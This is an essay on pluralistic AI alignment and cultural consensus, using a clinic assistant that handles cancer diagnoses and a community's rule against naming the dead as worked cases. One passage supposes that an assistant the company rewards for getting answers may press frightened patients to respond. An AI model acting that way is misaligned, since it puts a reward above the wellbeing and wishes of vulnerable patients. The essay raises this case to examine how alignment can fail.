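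In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that every consensus is the temporary result of somebody's power and always excludes someone. She objects that Rawls treats the exclusion of "unreasonable" doctrines as a moral requirement, when it is a political decision that others could contest. Once the winners describe their position as what all reasonable people accept, the losers have no respectable way to oppose it. *Neuroethics and AI ethics* raises a milder worry, that too much emphasis on consensus can hide cultural differences and may strike some communities as a type of colonialism.

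Mouffe hopes to turn enemies, who want to destroy each other, into adversaries, who fight hard but accept each other's right to take part. These adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these mean. So she excludes people too, on grounds close to Gabriel's. The practical difference is that she wants the majority to admit that it has drawn a line and to expect to argue about it again.

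This is good advice, but it doesn't follow that the line is unjust. An agreement against slavery excludes the slaveholder's view, and it ought to. It matters more what people exclude him from. They can refuse him a veto over the agreement and still listen to him, obey the same rules in dealing with him, and give him a fair trial if he breaks them. Gabriel offers two reasons for widening the conversation about AI: different people may know different parts of the truth, and people have a right to be heard on technologies that affect them. The second reason applies even to someone whose opinions contain no truth.

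Some who reject a moral agreement may still accept a bargain based on self-interest. Coeckelbergh worries that nationalism is closing off the dialogue pluralists depend on, since pluralism requires openness and nationalists insist on borders and difference. As an alternative, he suggests a Hobbesian argument that states need a few common rules for AI if they are to survive and have peace. Such rules would be a modus vivendi and would last only as long as the fear that motivated them, but they would bind governments that appeals to shared values could not persuade.

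### How much neutrality fairness needs

A meeting has to take place in some language, and its native speakers have an advantage. The participants can reduce that advantage by hiring interpreters, letting people submit their views in writing, and holding the next meeting somewhere else. Most people would call such a meeting fair even though it isn't neutral.

Procedures for finding shared values also make assumptions that suit some cultures better than others, so none can be neutral in the sense of favouring no one. A procedure can still be fair, but its organisers need to state their assumptions, give the people disadvantaged by them a real chance to change them, and avoid disadvantaging the same people every time. People who can't speak safely can't challenge those assumptions, so a government's assurance about its citizens' values is weak evidence where critics go to prison.

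No amount of care can make some choices neutral, including the choice between individual and family voices. But starting with the individual leaves much more room for the other voice than starting with the family does. A woman whom the clinic asks can reply that her son should decide, and the clinic can then deal with him. If the clinic asks only the son, she may never learn that there was anything to decide. The son can still object to his mother being asked at all. The company can honestly tell him that it gives her answer priority because the diagnosis is hers, and that he may argue against this, but it can't tell him that his own culture has already agreed.

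## What a culturally specific but open consensus looks like

If the company cannot tell the son that his own culture has already agreed to its policy, it needs an agreement that accurately reflects how much he and the patients' advocate share. The agreement would have to allow for their differences over family, privacy and machines, and still give either of them, or an outsider, a way to challenge it.

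### What the parties share and what they keep

The parties start from a shared core of principles and choose its central cases in advance. Each culture can have its own reasons for the principles, its own interpretations of them, its own institutions and its own permitted relations to technology. The agreement is open if new parties can join it, outsiders can criticise it and the parties can revise it.

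| Feature | In the clinic | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core | Nobody sends a patient's scan to her employer | The parties have nothing to appeal to when their rules conflict |
| Each party's own moral reasons | The advocate cites the patient's control over her life, and the son cites what families owe each other | People must adopt a foreign philosophy, or they comply only under pressure |
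| Local readings | Clinics differ on whom the doctor speaks to first if the patient has not said | The drafters' own reading becomes the rule everywhere |
| Local institutions | Complaints go to an ethics committee in one town and a council of family doctors in another | People have protections on paper but nobody they trust to enforce them |
| Permitted relations to technology, including refusal | One district uses the assistant only for bookings, and another does without it | Communities can say how they want the machine to behave, but not that they don't want it |
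| Openness to new parties | Clinics in another country can join | The founders' bargain binds people who had no part in it |
| Openness to outside criticism | A doctor abroad asks why patients hear bad news alone | A prejudice that all the parties share goes unnoticed |
| Openness to revision | The parties reword a question that frightened patients | Early mistakes become permanent |

Local interpretations could leave the shared core with no content, which is why the test for verbal agreement needs central cases. Admitting new parties could also destroy the core, as nearly happened when the employer joined the shared ranking. If every newcomer had a veto like his, the core would soon protect nobody, but newcomers with no say could only accept or reject terms set by others.

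A workable compromise is for newcomers to accept the central cases as they stand, bring their own reasons and local interpretations, and have the same right as the founders to propose changes. The employer could not join on these terms, because sending him the scan is one of the central cases. These terms favour the founders, so they are fair only if newcomers' proposals sometimes succeed.

Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, derive a core without asking people what they value. They propose five values as necessary for human existence: survival, sustaining later generations, society, education and truth. They argue that if humanity valued the opposite of any of these, it would die out, and nobody would remain to value anything. This argument gives newcomers a reason to accept a core they did not draft. But Hou and Green apply these values to groups, and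 a clinic can deceive one patient without threatening a group's survival, so the woman needs a core that also protects individuals.

### Criticism from outside

Amartya Sen, whose intersection approach produced the shared ranking, also explains why an agreement needs outside critics. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he distinguishes closed impartiality, in which only a group's members judge its arrangements, from open impartiality, in which they must also consider how those arrangements look from elsewhere. He regards Rawls's thought experiment as closed because only a society's members, or their representatives, choose its principles. Sen takes the open version from Adam Smith, who asked people to examine their conduct as impartial spectators would, including spectators from far away.

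Sen finds three faults in closed impartiality. A group's decisions can harm outsiders who get no hearing. Some decisions, such as those about migration, change who belongs to the group. And the members may share a prejudice that they would never notice by being fair to one another. Smith's example was ancient Greece, where custom allowed parents to abandon newborns to die and even philosophers defended the practice. The American doctors of 1961 are a closer parallel to the clinic, since they might have discussed the matter fairly among themselves without ever questioning their habit of hiding cancer diagnoses from patients.

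In Sen's view, outsiders get no vote. The members have to consider outsiders' arguments but may reject them. This fits An-Na'im's point that outsiders can't win a culture's internal argument for its members.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, give a further reason to listen to outsiders, though they don't draw this conclusion themselves. Children learn widely shared principles and purely local ones together, and breaking either kind brings the same disapproval, so people inside a culture find it hard to tell them apart. If that is right, the parties cannot separate the shared core from their local readings on their own.

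But outside criticism has often meant powerful people correcting weaker ones. In *Further Reflections on Cosmopolitanism's Uneasy Relationship with Pluralism*, David Wong (2024) retells a story from the *Zhuangzi* about a seabird that landed near the capital of Lu. The ruler honoured it with court music and the best meat, and the frightened bird died within three days. A company that tries to rescue patients from their families may likewise be imposing its own idea of what is good for them. Wong recommends humility, curiosity and a willingness to expand one's own idea of the good. The American clinic should therefore have to answer a Chinese doctor who thinks it cruel to give a dying woman the news alone, just as a Chinese clinic should have to answer an American who asks why the woman wasn't told.

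### The clinic, from booking to review

Suppose the company serves two clinics. Most people at the first regard a diagnosis as the patient's own, while most at the second regard it as family news. Both clinics accept the core principles that nobody outside the patient's family and medical team learns the result without her consent, and that whoever handles the news must act for her good. The clearest violations would be a clinic sending her scan to her employer, or a relative hiding the diagnosis so that she will sign over her house.

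The son accepts this core but has never accepted that his mother's wishes settle who hears first. The company therefore adds a safeguard, without claiming that everyone agreed to it. When an adult patient books a scan, the clinic asks her in private who should hear the result first. She can name herself, a relative or both together, she can change her answer at any time, and nobody tells her family what she chose.

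The local readings cover what the safeguard leaves open. If a patient at the first clinic doesn't answer, the doctor speaks to her. At the second, the doctor speaks to the relative she gave as a contact, and they arrange how she will hear within two days. The second clinic can also word the question so that naming a son seems as ordinary as naming oneself. Wong describes a Confucian distinction between *jing*, the standard norms, and *quan*, the discretion to depart from them in unusual circumstances. On this distinction, a doctor at either clinic might depart from the default for a patient who hasn't answered and whose husband died that week, but should record the reason.

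Asking patients probably matters more than which default the clinic chooses. Suppose, as a rough guide from the Korean American answers in the Los Angeles survey, that 47 of every 100 patients at the second clinic want to hear first. Always going to the family would go against the wishes of those 47. If the clinic asks and 80 patients answer, the default affects only the other 20. If those 20 have the same preferences as the rest, a family-first default goes against the wishes of about 9 and a patient-first default against about 11. Asking therefore helps about 38 patients in 100, while changing the default makes a difference of only one or two. The default would matter much more if few patients answered.

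The woman's scan shows that her cancer has spread. She attends the second clinic, but unlike most patients there, she asked to hear her results before her family does. The community does not let a machine deliver a diagnosis, so the assistant only books her an appointment with the doctor. When her son writes to ask for the result, the assistant replies that the clinic follows each patient's instructions and cannot discuss them, and it invites him to tell the doctor what might help his mother. Any relative who asks gets the same reply, so he learns nothing from it. He may still guess her choice when nobody calls him, and the safeguard can't protect her from his anger, so she also needs a nurse she can phone.

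If the patient had named her son, the doctor would speak to him. If she later asks the assistant whether she has cancer, it must not give a false answer. It can say that the doctor will answer her, and ask whether she wants to change her instructions. A community that refuses the assistant can have a nurse ask the same question in person. Its patients must not wait longer for appointments as a result, because the community would then be free to refuse only in theory.

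People also need a way to find out whether the arrangement works. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve that. He traces misalignment to a system's objectives, to what people can find out about it, and to whose interests count. All three could go wrong here. An assistant that the company rewards for getting answers may press frightened patients to respond. The woman cannot see what it told her son, and the clinic, which pays for it, may matter more to the company than she does.

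So a few months after each diagnosis, someone outside the clinic could ask patients and relatives whether the news came in the way they wanted. The clinics would publish the results, and reviewers from each clinic would question the other. If many patients who had stayed silent at the second clinic had wanted to hear the news first, its default would no longer be justified. Anyone affected could propose a change, including the son, who might argue against the safeguard itself, and the company would have to reply with reasons. This process would also test Gabriel's condition for a global consensus, that people still endorse its principles after seeing them in practice.

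### A community that does not name its dead

A clinic's rules mainly affect the people who use it. A rule against naming the dead, like the one in Roebourne, is harder to limit to one community, because a language model trained on text from around the world can name that community's dead to anyone who asks.

Such a rule can be more flexible than outsiders expect. When a famous Yolngu musician from northern Australia died in 2017, the media called him Dr G. Yunupingu, following Yolngu custom. His family later allowed the public use of his name and image again so that people would remember his work. A fixed list of banned names would misrepresent a norm like this, because the family can decide when it stops applying.

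An assistant in a local school could refer to the dead by kinship ("your mother's brother"), or ask before using a name. A filter would work less well, because somebody would have to keep a list of the very names that people avoid, and it would also block mentions of living people who share them. The names would remain in the model's parameters (the numbers set by training), and developers have found it hard to reliably remove particular facts from these. Gabriel adds, more generally, that training by reward pushes a system to get as much of something as it can, so it may be harder to make it respect a strict limit. Avoiding a name is a strict limit, since even one use breaks the rule.

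Outside the community, the model will still use the names. A student in Oslo who asks about Australian music will see the musician's name and may post it where a relative reads it. The case is a good test of Gabriel's three reasons for thinking we can't simply align AI with the principles of whichever society uses it.

**Some local practices are oppressive.** Gabriel argues that governing a territory does not give someone the right to decide how AI is used there. The naming rule need not oppress anyone, but people could misuse it. Suppose a man kills his wife and his allies cite the rule to stop her sisters from naming her to the police. An assistant should help the sisters report the crime, whatever the local reading. Cases like this justify a few limits on every local reading, but not a worldwide rule about how to speak of the dead.

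**Decent societies also come into conflict.** Gabriel cites the psychologist Joshua Greene, who calls this the tragedy of common-sense morality: well-meaning groups fight because each finds its own moral view obvious. At Holocaust memorials, people read out victims' names so that nobody forgets them, while in other communities silence shows respect. These groups need a rule about whose norm applies, for example that the dead person's family decides, but they don't have to agree on what the living owe the dead. Courts already have such rules for marriages and inheritances that involve two countries. Letting the family decide works less well when its members disagree, or when the dead person was a musician whose listeners also have some claim to speak about him.

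**The technology may be impossible to localise.** This is Gabriel's strongest reason in the case of the dead, though it applies to some parts more than others. Developers can localise much of a model's behaviour by giving it different instructions in different places, but they can't easily localise what it learned in training or stop people from copying its answers across borders. The company that trains the model therefore has duties that no local operator can carry out, such as consulting communities before it uses their recordings.

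Gabriel is right that purely domestic principles are not enough. They also need limits, a rule for conflicts and some duties for the developer, but these additions are compatible with many local interpretations.

### Three kinds of pluralistic model

A company that wanted to build local readings into a language model would have to decide what it means for a model to be pluralistic. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three kinds:

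- **Overton pluralism:** the model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. If *W*(*x*) is the set of reasonable answers to question *x*, the model returns the whole of *W*(*x*). The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** given a question *x* and an attribute *a*, such as a culture or a philosophy, the model returns an answer that faithfully reflects *a*.
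- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

If the son asks whether his mother ought to know, an Overton pluralistic answer would serve him well because it would give the case for each reasonable view. Someone must still decide which views are reasonable, and a poor choice could make a fringe opinion look respectable. The approach also doesn't help when the scan arrives, because the assistant then has to choose whether to go to the son first.

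Distributional pluralism would be absurd in the clinic, because if 47% of a population favoured telling the patient, the assistant would tell 47% of patients, chosen at random. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for tasks such as simulating a population or trying out a survey.

Steerable pluralism suits local readings best, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes cultural alignment as a popular use of it. The result depends heavily on which attribute is used to steer the assistant. If the attribute is "Korean", the assistant has to guess from a patient's ethnicity what she wants, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can lead to stereotypes. The assistant doesn't need to guess when it is steered by the patient's own answer or by the reading her clinic has published.

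Some of the tests that Sorensen and colleagues propose for such models require a common measure of value. For example, a test might combine a model's scores for honesty and kindness into *w*₁*o*₁ + *w*₂*o*₂ and check whether the model adapts when the weights change. They acknowledge that combining scores this way is incompatible with the view that values are incommensurable. Another of their tests reports each score separately, so it needs no common measure.

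Their own experiment suggests that ordinary training makes models less pluralistic. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions with those of people in Japan, the United States and Germany, before and after developers trained the models to be helpful and follow instructions. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, the distance between Google's Gemma and Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and its distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance between Japanese and American respondents was only 0.26. Training therefore moved Gemma away from both populations by similar amounts rather than simply making it more American, partly because trained models tend to concentrate on a few answers. The models are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions is different from giving advice.

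### Managing disagreement

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, object to a common assumption about alignment that people would come to agree on a single ethics with enough time, information and reasoning. They call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence. One example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should follow what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They drop the axiom and ask how people can live together if their disagreements never end.

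Building on *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), they argue that an AI system should behave appropriately for its setting. A risky joke may be appropriate from an assistant for comedy writers but not from one that provides technical support. A single assistant for every setting has to be bland enough for the strictest one. They recommend four design principles: give systems more information about their context, let communities shape the norms, keep updating the systems from feedback, and spread authority over many overlapping bodies.

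This fits the clinics well, since neither has to wait for the other to change its mind. However, Leibo and colleagues are less demanding than Rawls about what holds a society together. They say coercion, self-interest and habit can keep it stable, as can respect for fair procedures. A family in which the woman never dares to ask about her illness could be stable, and its peace would have value, but an agreement that rests on her silence is not a consensus.

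Their call for more context also creates a privacy risk. An assistant that knew the family's religion, income and quarrels might behave more appropriately, but it would know things the family never chose to share. Leibo and colleagues recognise this and suggest protections such as processing data on the user's own device. For the clinic's purpose, asking the patient one question is less intrusive and more reliable.

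They also keep something like a shared core. They treat the condemnation of war crimes as a practical protection for coexistence, without claiming it is a timeless truth. Communities may customise AI only within "broader societal constraints", and the developer of the underlying model would maintain basic safety limits. Someone still has to choose these limits, and people who don't expect to converge will disagree about them too.

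### Who sets the local norms

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish rules for their models that address cultural differences. In 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI asked its models to respond to moral questions by setting out relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, generally without taking sides. But it also asked them to call out violations of basic human rights. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity.

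Both companies combine a small core with respect for local views. But they divide authority between themselves, the businesses that build on their models and the users, so a community as such has no place in the hierarchy. The clinic can write instructions because it is a customer, but the Yolngu can write them only if some business or user acts for them, and those instructions will not reach the student in Oslo.

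Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, describe ways to give communities more control. Local groups could form cooperatives that write their own norms as an add-on to a general model, and members who disagreed could leave and make another version. In Modular Pluralism, a general model works with small models that each represent one community, and developers can add a community without retraining the general model. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present several perspectives. That may be cheaper, but a community can't withdraw its part from a single model.

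Laukkonen and colleagues also imagine a market in which parents could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. But the child would live with the parents' choice. A market may also neglect peoples too small or poor to attract a supplier.

Local control can also be closed. Laukkonen and colleagues cite China, where generative AI must by law follow the "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party. This adapts AI to the country as a whole, but citizens who interpret those values differently get no version of their own.

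### Fit and stereotype

Researchers have more often tested whether models can imitate a culture than whether the imitation helps anyone. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues told OpenAI models to answer survey questions as a person from a particular country. With the later models, this brought the answers closer to those of real respondents for 71% to 81% of countries and territories. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus and colleagues also found that naming a country moved a model's answers towards those of people there, but that the answers could reflect harmful stereotypes.

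A model can also match people's answers for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how language models make decisions for organisations. It reports that in one domain, models were about equally accurate even though they differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's way of deciding. The same could happen with cultures. A model might associate a family's surname with obedient mothers and so correctly predict that the family wants to hear first.

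Consulting the community doesn't guarantee a clear target either. *LIVS* (2025), a paper from the public-spaces project that Mushkani describes, reports that about half of the comparisons were neutral and presents this as a sign that no single, fixed alignment resolves every local conflict.

Researchers could test this directly by giving members of a culture either an adapted or an ordinary assistant, without telling them which, and asking them weeks later whether it had understood what they wanted. The researchers should report dissenters' results separately. If the adapted assistant pleased most patients at the second clinic but ignored those who wanted to hear first, its average score could rise while the woman was worse off.

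### A commitment that cannot be optional

Laukkonen and colleagues, whose affiliations include Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, want AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They accept that cultures disagree about what flourishing is, but argue that developers must rely on values that "embrace, or at the very least do not preclude, liberty and pluralism themselves", because otherwise communities could not keep deliberating and changing.

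Critics can object that this brings back the liberal doctrine pluralists had promised not to impose. Laukkonen and colleagues concede much of this. They write that some cultures explicitly denounce values such as individual agency and free thinking, that every view comes from a particular standpoint, and that any choice of values will seem less than ideal or even harmful to many people.

Embracing liberty and not precluding it, the two halves of their formula, need separate answers. Embracing liberty would require an assistant in a monastery to encourage the monks to question their vows. Not precluding it would only forbid the assistant to deceive a monk who asks how to leave, or to report him to the abbot. This demand is much weaker, and a monastery that wants willing monks has its own reasons to accept it.

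Pluralism between groups is also easier to defend than liberty within them. An agreement with several local readings can't include a party that would forbid everyone else's, so it requires some tolerance between groups, but this doesn't guarantee individuals any freedom within their own group. The Ottoman Empire, for example, let Christian and Jewish communities run many of their own affairs, but those communities could punish members who broke with their faith.

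The woman's private question is a matter of liberty within groups, so the critics are right that the safeguard rests on a moral commitment beyond tolerance between cultures. But that commitment need not depend on a liberal philosophy. The Thai reformers Taylor describes base respect for a person's autonomy on Buddhist nonviolence. In *Navigating AI Value Conflicts*, Xie draws on the Chinese ideals of "harmony in diversity" and "seeking common ground while reserving differences" to arrive at baseline standards and procedural safeguards within which values can differ. However, she also relies on Western theories of discourse and on the rule of law.

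The son may accept none of these reasons. Even so, he has more of a say if his mother is asked first than she would have if only he were asked.
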